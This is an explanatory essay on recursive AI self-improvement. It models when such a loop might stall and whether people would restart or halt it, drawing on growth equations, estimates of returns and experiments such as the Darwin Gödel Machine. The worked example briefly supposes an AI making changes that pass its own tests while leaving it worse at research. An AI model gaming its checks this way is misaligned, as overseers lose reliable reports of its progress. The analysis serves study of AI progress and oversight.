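# Stalls in recursive self-improvement, and whether people would restart or halt it

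## What recursive self-improvement is and what counts as a stall

In recursive self-improvement, an AI does AI research that produces systems better at AI research, and those systems then do the next round. Many forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on this process and tend to assume that, once strong enough, it will continue to far higher capability. It might instead stall, which means stopping early at a level where the AI still does plenty of useful work but that work no longer makes it better at AI research. People would then have to decide whether to help the system past the stall or leave it where it is.

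The underlying argument dates from 1965 and comes from the mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good's argument implicitly requires the process to repeat, with each AI creating another that is better at AI research than itself.

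Good's machine is already better than everyone at everything, so it would not need people for any part of the research. A less capable machine might still need them. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, Good credited machines with greater speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people with greater imagination. A research system with that mix of strengths might improve itself for a while and then run short of ideas.

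### From assisted to autonomous improvement

The modern form of the argument concerns AI laboratories, which use their current models to help build the next ones. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) lists the jobs that go into a model: working on the theory, writing the code, building the systems that take toy models up to production scale, looking for new training data or ways to generate it, and checking that the result will not cause harm. AI can take over parts of this work, most clearly the coding. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) notes that once code written by a model goes into the systems that train and test later models, the AI is helping to shape its own future development. A research loop is one full round of this process, from a system's research work to a better system doing that work.

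An AI can do anything from a little of the work in a round to all of it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises a continuum described by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Before 2023 people wrote all the code. Then chatbots helped them, then coding agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) worked more independently, and now agents delegate work to other agents. At the far end, agents would design and train their own successors. Duan and colleagues have proposed a scale with five levels. People lead most of the development at the lower levels, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), and the top level is improvement of the improvement process itself, according to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026). In June 2026 Business Standard wrote that no AI system could yet build its successor without significant human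 involvement.

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. This broad usage suits the subject of stalls because a narrower one would exclude many of them by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses the term broadly. It gives "self" a purely structural sense and warns against reading much into the word, but it connects an explosive outcome particularly with systems that can improve fully autonomously. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which may include the researchers, the computers and the organisation as well as the models.

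### Takeoff and crossover

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, lists his classes as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days).

Bostrom also called a point along the way the crossover, beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by others' work on it. The reading-group post restates this as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs, and uses Google to show how far ordinary projects are from it. Suppose Google changed its search engine so that people could find things 10% faster. If Google's staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching the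 web, or 0.5% of their working time, the company would save 0.05% of its working time and make its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast, which is too little feedback to notice. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and arranged their meals, a 10% gain in all of them at once might make the staff close to 10% more productive, and Google would have reached the crossover.

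A comment under the post adds that even very fast growth does not imply crossover. A project can grow quickly while still getting most of what it uses from the outside world, which is also improving.

A stall can happen before or after the crossover. Before it, people supply most of the progress, so a stall in the AI's part slows progress only a little. After it, the same stall would stop most of the progress at once. Bostrom describes feedback that takes hold at the crossover and keeps improving the system from there, but the definition does not guarantee this. The AI could be doing nearly all of the work on itself with smaller and smaller gains.

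### What a stall is, and what it is not

Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that clear frameworks do not yet exist for thinking about where recursive self-improvement is likely to lead. One possible outcome is a stall, a point well below any final limit at which an AI's own work no longer makes it better at improving itself.

A stall is measured by skill at AI research, so a stalled system might still get better at chess or at selling insurance. The words "no longer" exclude a system that never improved itself unaided, because it never started. The definition also sets aside outside help, meaning any ideas, judgement, data, computing power or engineering that people add to the loop. Outside help that gets a stalled loop improving again by its own work is a restart.

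One way to test for a stall is to let the loop run for several more rounds with the computing power it already has and no new help, then compare how well the first and last systems do AI research. If the last is no better, the loop has stalled. Gains may shrink slowly for a long time as a loop runs down, so a gain too small to detect over several rounds has to count as none.

A slowdown is milder, because growth continues at a lower rate. Ord separates limits on how high an AI's ability can go from limits on how fast it can rise. A speed limit bends the curve towards a straight line or steady exponential growth, neither of which flattens out. He finds a minimum time for each round of the loop particularly likely, because training a better model or developing a new way to make chips takes a certain amount of time. The AI can still improve every round when the loop is running at that minimum.

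Whether progress is slowing can also depend on the units. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A full stall doesn't have this ambiguity, because a program that stays flat on one scale also stays flat on the other.

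A ceiling is a level that no further work of any kind could raise, given the resources available. People often run it together with a stall. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain raises the question of whether there is a ceiling on how capable current AI systems can be, and then adds "at least how capable without needing human help and imagination". The addition changes the question, since a limit that human help could lift is a stall. Ord lists the places where an intelligence explosion might level off:

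- Limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict.
- Limits of intelligence per unit of resource. The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it is slow.
- Limits of the hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- Limits of the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may do much less with its computing power than some other design would.
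- Limits of training data, which leaves out a lot about many domains, especially what people cannot easily put into words.
- Earlier limits, where the ascent stalls before any of the above because of limitations in the starting AI.

Only the limits of intelligence itself and of intelligence per unit of resource are clearly ceilings. The earlier limits are clearly stalls. Limits in hardware, algorithms and data can be either, depending on whether people could get past an obstacle that the AI cannot. If neural networks can't be improved any further, and people can find a better design but the AI can't, the AI has stalled. It has also stalled if it lacks data that only people can collect. Ord complains that discussions sometimes tacitly assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. He thinks it might level off well below them, for instance because a system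 strains under its own growing size or complexity. Burtsev's model is compatible with this view. In it, self-amplifying progress can die out as research within one paradigm gets harder, but a major scientific advance may revive it, so the end of such progress is not evidence of a final ceiling.

A halt is a decision by people to stop a running loop, or not to restart a stalled one. Ord mentions enforced pauses at set levels of capability as one form this could take. A halted loop and a stalled one look alike from the outside, because the models stop improving in both. But a halted loop resumes improving when people lift the halt, while a stalled one does not improve even when people allow it to. A loop can be both stalled and halted if it stalls and people then choose not to restart it.

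Self-improvement can also seem to have stalled when only the measurement has stopped rising. Benchmarks score a system by the share of a set of tasks that it completes, so once a system scores 100%, its successors can't score higher, however much better they are. Measures with no maximum have the opposite fault, because they can rise steeply even when self-improvement has stalled. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks models' time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's benchmark, and that the system might still lack creativity or the capacity to go on learning.

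### Three hard cases

Some systems improve only when people choose their research questions. In Der Spiegel (2026), a researcher named Yang argues that today's models are like this. He says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that goal into smaller tasks without help, whereas people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang therefore denies that the present process is genuine recursive self-improvement, though Ord's usage would include it. Whether a system has stalled does not depend on which usage is right. Choosing questions takes judgement, and judgement supplied by people is outside help, so the test is how the system does without it. An AI that has never chosen well enough to improve alone has not yet started, but one that used to and now cannot has stalled, even if people and the AI together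 are making rapid progress.

The same case shows how helping a stalled loop differs from restarting it. If people supply one good research direction and the AI then finds the next five itself, they have restarted the loop. If they have to supply every direction, the loop is still stalled and progress depends on them. Burtsev would describe this team of people and AI differently, because he counts the people as part of the system and allows that progress could be self-amplifying with them in it. Both descriptions can be true of one laboratory, since his concerns whether its progress will compound, while the definition of a stall concerns whether the AI could keep going without the people.

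A system that gets faster but no better at research is harder to classify. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that AI agents make their products, such as model training, more efficient, while the efficiency of the research process behind those products stays fixed. Yampolskiy's classification, reported in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), similarly separates weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and meets diminishing returns, from strong self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve.

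Greater speed can count as self-improvement. Ord notes that in several recent models, efficiency gains alone produce explosive growth, because a more efficient AI supplies more research labour from the same chips. Burtsev also measures research ability by the falling cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, so doing the same work at a lower cost counts as an improvement.

A sensible test for a stall is whether working faster leads to further gains. Ord imagines a fixed agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work. Each round might take seconds and the agent might find some improvements, but he thinks it very unlikely to take off while the model stays the same. That loop stalls quickly. A system has not stalled if it uses the time it saves to run experiments it had no time for before, and learns from them how to save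 more, even if its hypotheses are no cleverer than they were. A stalled loop's speed is not harmless, though. Working faster won't get a system past a problem that is beyond it, but the system will get through everything short of that problem sooner. Ord gives the example of a plain tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

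A stall is most likely to mislead outsiders when people and AI work together and only the AI stops contributing. By the definition the AI has stalled, but the models keep improving because people are still working on them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, whose figures roughly illustrate this. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two and, with substantial uncertainty, attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code. If the old pace was one unit a year, the new pace is two, and the AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit. Without the AI's contribution, progress would fall to about 1.2 units a year. Despite this large drop, new models would still beat old ones, and the pace would still be above the historical one.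 An outsider could as easily attribute the drop to harder problems or a shortage of chips.

One commenter on the 2014 reading-group post anticipated this difficulty, using the example of a child who learns to count pennies. The child gets faster with practice, which is self-improvement, and then faster still when someone shows them how to count in groups of five. Anyone who saw only the counting times would have trouble telling the two gains apart. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark is not enough to settle the question. Settling it requires estimates, over successive development cycles, of how much each gain in research ability adds to later research and how fast that research is getting harder. The laboratories hold most of the data for such estimates. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies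 develop similar techniques.

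## A simple model of a stall and of outside help

Much of the recent mathematical work on recursive self-improvement starts from one short equation, in which an AI's capability at research determines how fast that capability grows. With A for capability, it reads:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The left side is the rate at which A changes over time, k sets the overall pace, and r determines how much a rise in A speeds up further growth. Ord works through the cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If r is 1, A grows in proportion to its size and doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. An r of ½ gives quadratic growth, and an r of 0 gives a straight line. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and A passes every finite level before a certain date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this literally.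 The usual view is that something will stop the real process first, though the equation might still fit a large part of the growth before then.

### Where r comes from

The equation has its roots in the economics of research, and in particular in a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating work and having to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that AI research has already used up.

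With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model is slower than exponential. AI changes that by supplying the labour. If C is the computing power available for research, and A is how efficiently the AI turns computing power into research, then L = CA. Substituting CA for L gives:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If C is fixed, this reduces to the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β. So r exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β, that is, when the extra labour from a better AI more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

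### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed the same. They use r for the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles.

They explain it with a toy model. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency with which such AIs run, so after two months the same hardware can run two of them. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only three and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if this pattern continues, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Doublings take equal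 time when each needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, which is where their r equals 1.

Forethought's r is λ/β in the notation above, while Ord's is 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.3, for example, Ord's r is 1.3 and Forethought's is 2. The two measures differ most at zero, where Ord's r means linear growth and Forethought's means no progress however much effort goes in. The estimates that follow all use Forethought's r.

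Researchers can estimate this number before research is fully automated. Eth and Davidson do so by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown, drawing largely on work by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider the image recognition figure the most relevant of the five to leading AI systems, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4.

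These figures leave out some gains, such as entirely new capabilities, and including them raises the overall estimate to about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers it to about 0.5 to 2, because past software gains came while computing power was growing fast, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. A loop on fixed hardware would not have that advantage. The adjustment is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it matters a lot because it moves the threshold of 1 from the edge of the range to well inside it.

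Later estimates haven't settled whether r is above or below the threshold. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, and calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

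Tadepalli splits r into the return on efficiency (how much research a unit of computing power yields on tasks that AI can already do) and the return on capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do). Both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating, because greater efficiency doesn't help with tasks that only people can do, and a wider range of tasks spreads a fixed stock of computing power more thinly. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The estimated return on capability is 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22). Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as the probability of an explosion.

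### Feedback strength

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach the same threshold by tracing an improvement round the loop. Suppose AI software becomes 1% more efficient. Capability rises by some percentage, which raises the amount of research by some percentage, which raises efficiency by a further percentage. Multiplying the three responses gives the feedback strength, which is how much further progress one unit of progress causes through the loop. If AI does all the research, and a 1% gain in efficiency supplies 1% more research labour, the feedback strength equals Forethought's r. It is lower while research still depends heavily on people, and Cunningham and colleagues tentatively put today's value below one.

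A nuclear chain reaction has a similar threshold. Each fission releases neutrons, some of which cause further fissions. If each fission causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies away. At exactly one it holds steady, and above one it grows. The speed of growth also depends on the time between one fission and the next, which physicists call the generation time. Ord uses the same term for the time taken by one cycle of the research loop.

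The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is misleading when feedback strength is below one. A neutron is used up when it causes a fission, so a weak chain reaction stops. An AI that has stopped getting better can still do research at its old standard. In the usual equation, that research always yields some improvement, so weak feedback slows the loop but never stops it.

### Why the usual equation cannot stall

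However low r is, $kA^r$ is above zero at every level of A. If Forethought's r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. Ten doublings multiply capability about a thousandfold. The next one still happens, but it takes nearly 20 times as long as the first. Ord includes the extreme case of an exponent of −999, where A rises roughly as the thousandth root of time. A laboratory that tested such a system over several rounds would find no gain and would reasonably call it stalled. But the equation contains no obstacle that people could help the system get past.

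This follows from treating better AI as more labour. In the equation, more labour always means more progress, so enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If he is right, there may be problems that no number of copies of a given AI can solve, and a loop that had to solve one would stop there.

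Ord's more general equation leaves room for such a stop:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

The function f can have any shape, but growth can continue without limit only if f stays above zero at every level from the starting point upwards. Ord calls this the positivity condition, and he needs it because he is studying the most explosive kinds of growth. A stall occurs when the condition fails, at a level where f falls to zero because the AI's own work no longer adds anything.

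The shape of f beyond that level makes no difference to a system that can't reach it, even if capability would double every day there. The time for each small step up is the size of the step divided by f, so a low f means a long wait and an f of zero means waiting forever. Ord notes that fast growth at some levels can make up for slow growth at others, as long as f is positive throughout. For the same reason, small changes to f usually don't alter the long-run course of growth unless they push f to zero or below at some level.

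The general equation describes smooth growth, but real systems improve in steps, and a large enough step can skip a narrow gap. A loop at 1.9 that gains 20% a round will jump to 2.28, passing over the range between 2 and 2.1 where its work adds nothing.

### What measurement can and cannot show

Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The same holds for a stall. The estimates of r above all describe how progress has responded to research at levels AI has already reached. An r of 4 would be good evidence that growth will speed up for a while, but little evidence about whether f falls to zero at some higher level. Forethought accepts that r must drop to 0 at the fundamental limits of what fixed hardware can do, but sees no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above the first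 fully automated AI researchers. Even if the limits are much higher, progress could stall well before reaching them.

Shrinking gains would give some warning of a stall if f fell gradually, but there would be no warning if it dropped suddenly. Even in the gradual case the warning would be ambiguous, because gains also shrink as the AI enters a slow stretch that it can get through alone.

A minimum generation time limits speed without causing a stall. Ord shows why short rounds matter with a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they help to improve. Each doubling of chip speed halves the time needed for the next, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Ord doubts that real rounds could keep shrinking like this. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can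 take three months or more, though Forethought expects that more efficient training could shorten them.

Such a minimum rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but not fast growth. If each round took three months and raised capability by 20%, capability would roughly double every year. In a stall the rounds add nothing, so shortening them doesn't help.

### An example with a gap

The following numbers are only an illustration. An AI starts with a capability of 1 and gains 20% each round from its own work, except that its work adds nothing while its capability is between 2 and 3. Its capability rises to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and 2.07, then stops rising. Anyone watching those four rounds would have seen a steady 20% gain.

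Suppose people start to help, and their work adds 0.1 a round. The AI is 0.93 short of 3, so it passes 3 in the tenth round of help. People can then stop helping. The AI reaches 3.69 in the next round and keeps growing by 20% a round, as before.

The crossing takes longer if the AI does damage while it is in the gap, for example by making changes that score well on its own tests but leave it worse at research. If those changes set it back by 0.05 a round, the net gain is only 0.05, and the crossing takes 19 rounds instead of ten. Near the break-even point, small differences in help have large effects. With help of 0.06 a round, the crossing would take 93 rounds, and with 0.05 the AI would stay at 2.07 forever. With less help, the AI would slip below 2, recover by its own work, re-enter the gap and slip again, without ever getting above about 2.45. People who could recognise the harmful changes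 would do better to reject them, which would bring the crossing back to ten rounds.

Finally, suppose that the AI's own work adds nothing at any level above 2. With help of 0.1 a round, the AI also passes 3 in the tenth round. If people then stop helping, it stays at 3.07.

The table compares the three cases, with help of 0.1 a round that ends once capability passes 3.

| Rounds since the stall | Gap from 2 to 3 | Same gap, with harmful changes | Nothing beyond 2 |
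|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 2.32 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 2.57 | 3.07 |
| 11 | 3.69 | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| 15 | 7.65 | 2.82 | 3.07 |
| 19 | 15.86 | 3.02 | 3.07 |
| 20 | 19.03 | 3.63 | 3.07 |

### Gaps and exhausted returns

A stall can therefore be a gap, which people need to help the AI across only once, or it can mean that the returns to the AI's own work have run out, so that any further progress will always need help. People can still raise the AI's capability in both cases, so neither is a ceiling, but only a gap allows a restart. In the example, ten rounds of help directly add 1.0 to the AI's capability, which is the whole gain if returns have run out. If the help gets the AI across a gap, it also makes possible all the growth that follows.

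Cunningham and colleagues describe one way returns could run out while the AI is still very productive. Suppose a system must run two processes, and the AI can reduce the computation needed for only one of them. If both need the same amount at the start, the AI can at most halve the total, even if it reduces its own part to almost nothing. After that, the total falls only as fast as people improve the other part. The loop would then have stalled, however good the AI was at its own part, and would start again only if the AI learned to improve the other part as well.

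There may also be intermediate cases, with several gaps and stretches of independent growth between them. If the gaps are wide and the stretches short, people will be helping most of the time, and the result will be hard to tell from exhausted returns. In practice, the important measure is how much the AI grows by itself for each unit of help.

People can't find out where the gap ends, or whether it ends, by helping for a few rounds and then stopping. In the example, an AI left alone at 2.5 stays at 2.5 whether the far side of the gap is at 3 or doesn't exist. A gap with gradual edges would be easier to recognise, because the AI would start to contribute a little before it got across, and each round would need less help than the last. With sharp edges, the first sign that help has worked comes when the AI is already past the gap and growing by itself.

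## Why self-improvement could stop partway

An AI's own work could stop making it better at research for at least five reasons. It may need an idea that it can't find, fail to tell good changes from bad ones, run short of computing power or of data, or become too complex to understand itself. Any of these can slow self-improvement for years without stopping it, so each causes a stall only if some further condition holds. An AI might also be able to improve itself and choose not to.

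### A missing idea

A language model that does research proposes changes that resemble what it has learned, tests them and keeps the ones that help. Its successor will have learned from much the same material, so it will tend to propose similar changes. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to make laboratories extremely good at this step-by-step optimisation, but doubts it will produce new paradigms, such as models that go on learning while in use. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (Transformer), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, also expects even a very good automated researcher to be weak at producing new paradigms.

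A missing idea could stop the loop or only delay it, depending on how likely the AI is to find the idea. Suppose that one attempt in a million would succeed, and that 10,000 agents make ten attempts each a day. On average, they will find the idea in ten days. But Lambert points out that copies of one model draw on the same range of solutions. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 daily attempts are different, the average wait is nearly three years. If the AI's way of searching has no chance of producing the idea, the AI will never find it, however many agents are added.

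An AI might get past this by searching more widely, for instance by keeping unpromising designs to build on later. That takes computing power and may not work. Outside help could take very little effort, since people might be able to explain the missing idea in a paragraph. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the early years of ChatGPT, describes AI progress as a series of S-shaped curves. Each curve flattens, and progress resumes when someone introduces a new kind of capability, such as memory. If one idea is enough to start a new curve, the stall was a gap that people could fill by supplying that idea.

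### Telling good changes from bad ones

A self-improvement loop also needs a way to decide which changes to keep. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. Even a new testing tool may help a coding agent in one setting and hinder it in another.

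The alternative is to try each change and measure the result. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but less well for research judgement or a model's usefulness to people. Lambert notes that a model can get better at predicting text, the standard measure during training, without users finding it more productive.

A flawed test can stop a self-improvement loop while helpful changes are still available. Suppose a system's test accepts 80% of helpful changes and 5% of harmful ones, and both kinds have equally large effects. If 100 of every 1,000 proposals are helpful and the rest are harmful, the system accepts 80 helpful changes and 45 harmful ones, and it improves. Once it has made the easier improvements, perhaps only 50 in 1,000 are helpful. It then accepts 40 helpful changes and about 48 harmful ones, so it gets slightly worse and the loop stalls.

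If the test's mistakes are random, the AI can correct for them by testing each change several times. Repetition doesn't help if the AI has a wrong idea of what counts as an improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes cases in which a model's faulty reflection reinforces its mistaken beliefs. To change how it judges improvements, the AI would have to evaluate the new standard, presumably by using the old one.

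People can help by judging the changes themselves, but then they have to take part in every round, as they do when returns have run out. A reliable new automatic test would be better, because the AI could use it without further help, at least until it got good enough to need a harder one.

### Too little computing power for experiments

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* roughly guesses that full automation might effectively multiply the number of people working on AI by 100. The number of chips available for experiments would not increase to match, so most of the new researchers' ideas would go untested.

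Better judgement about what to test makes up for some of this. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive (this r has nothing to do with the one in the growth equations), the chance that a given test is productive is

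$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)r$$

If half of all hypotheses are productive, a researcher who tests 10% of the unproductive ones (β = 0.1) progresses only 1.7 times as fast as one who tests 90% of them (β = 0.9). If 1% of hypotheses are productive, the ratio is 8.3. It can never exceed 9, because good judgement avoids wasted tests but doesn't make any test shorter. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who never tested an unproductive hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, compared with 9.4 when they were digital.

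The model leaves out the important possibility that the AI finds ways to test ideas with less compute. It might try them on small AI models and predict from the results how a large one would behave. AI research is also mostly digital, although the biggest experiments use many chips for a long time.

A fixed stock of chips usually slows a self-improvement loop, because the loop can keep running some number of experiments every month. It would stop the loop if the next improvement showed up only in an experiment too big for the whole stock. If people couldn't make further progress with the same chips either, the loop would have reached the limit of those chips, and buying more would raise that limit. An AI can use its chips more efficiently without help, but company leaders decide how many it gets. Lambert doubts that they would let AI models experiment unsupervised with billions of dollars'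 worth of computing power.

### Too little data of the right kind

Today's models learned a great deal from text people wrote, and *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that such text is unlikely to take them past human ability. Models can also produce their own training material. This works well in mathematics because checking an answer is easier than finding one, so a model can generate many problems and keep those whose solutions check out. Unchecked material is riskier. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite work by Shumailov and colleagues on model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous one's output and loses some of its variety. Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny share of model-generated material can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

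Some of the skills that AI research needs are hard to learn from text. Reed's list includes research taste, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computer clusters and making the chips for them. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he expects that collecting enough data to begin would take months and that the first attempt would fail. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI laboratories, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce human experts and that rushing it produces "slop".

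Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than self-driving cars have needed, so learning methods much more efficient than those used for AI today must be possible. Davidson thinks that automated researchers would probably find one quickly, and that an AI using it could then learn new fields from a small amount of human data.

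Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about how long this will take. That is a fair summary for a laboratory, where people can collect whatever data is missing. But an AI working alone can't film TSMC's staff at work. A shortage that delays a laboratory by a few years could stop the AI's unaided progress completely unless it finds a more efficient way of learning, which would mean the real obstacle was a missing idea. Otherwise, people would have to supply recordings, demonstrations or access to real workplaces. Doing this once might be enough if the skills carry over to other fields, but people would have to keep helping if every skill needs its own data.

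### Complexity that outgrows understanding

Each part added to a system can interfere with the parts already there. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact, and a system of 200 has 19,900, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check. Lambert expects this to hold AI back, and borrows the term "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. In Lambert's experience, over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training a model comes from gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance.

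In most cases, complexity would slow self-improvement without stopping it. The economic models already allow for ideas getting harder to find, and growth in them slows but continues. Complexity would cause a stall only if the AI understood its own workings so poorly that its average change did as much harm as good. The AI might prevent this by simplifying itself or rebuilding itself in separate parts. People could also make these changes, but only if they still understood the system, and after many rounds of automated changes they might understand it less well than the AI does.

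Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest instead that self-improving AI faces a threshold like one the mathematician John von Neumann proposed in the late 1940s. Von Neumann considered why machines only make things simpler than themselves, while living organisms evolve into more complex forms. He concluded that a machine can make something more complex than itself only if the machine is above a critical size. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that an AI system must be able to form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself to cross the threshold, and they believe that current language models fall short. The idea is speculative, and the requirement may be too strict, since the people who improve language models make progress by experiment without a complete description of them.

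### Programs that modified themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues began with a simple coding agent made of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the program picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The program then tested the new version and added it to the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

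The agents' scores rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks in existing software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Their changes to themselves included better editing tools and a way to review one another's work.

Two comparisons help to explain the gains. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never worked on further improvements. This version did worse than the full system, which is evidence that the full system's improvement was recursive. In the other, there was no archive and each agent built on the latest version. This version also did worse, which suggests that keeping weaker agents as alternative starting points helped the program get out of dead ends.

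The 50% is the score at the end of the run, so it doesn't show whether progress had levelled off. Coding agents have since passed 75% on the same benchmark (Liang, 2026, *The Novelty Bottleneck*), so there was room to improve. A higher score also doesn't directly measure skill at self-improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that a better coder will be better at rewriting its own code. That is plausible on SWE-bench, but less so on Polyglot, where the agents used Claude to modify themselves and a different model, o3-mini, to take the tests.

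An earlier program called STOP, by Zelikman and colleagues, shows how much the starting model matters. STOP has an "improver" that takes a program and looks for a version that scores better, and it then runs the improver on its own code. *Dalek* (2026) reports that average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. The procedure was the same in each case, so the weaker models' changes seem to have made the improver worse.

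Without an outside check, gains tend to run out quickly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note that gains from Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, level off after a few iterations. They also cite Huang and colleagues' finding that models without outside feedback often make their reasoning worse by revising it. Both results concern a model's answers rather than the model itself, but the same weakness could do more lasting damage in self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues tried in 2024. In that method, a model generates and grades its own training data, so a mistake in its grading can pass into the next model.

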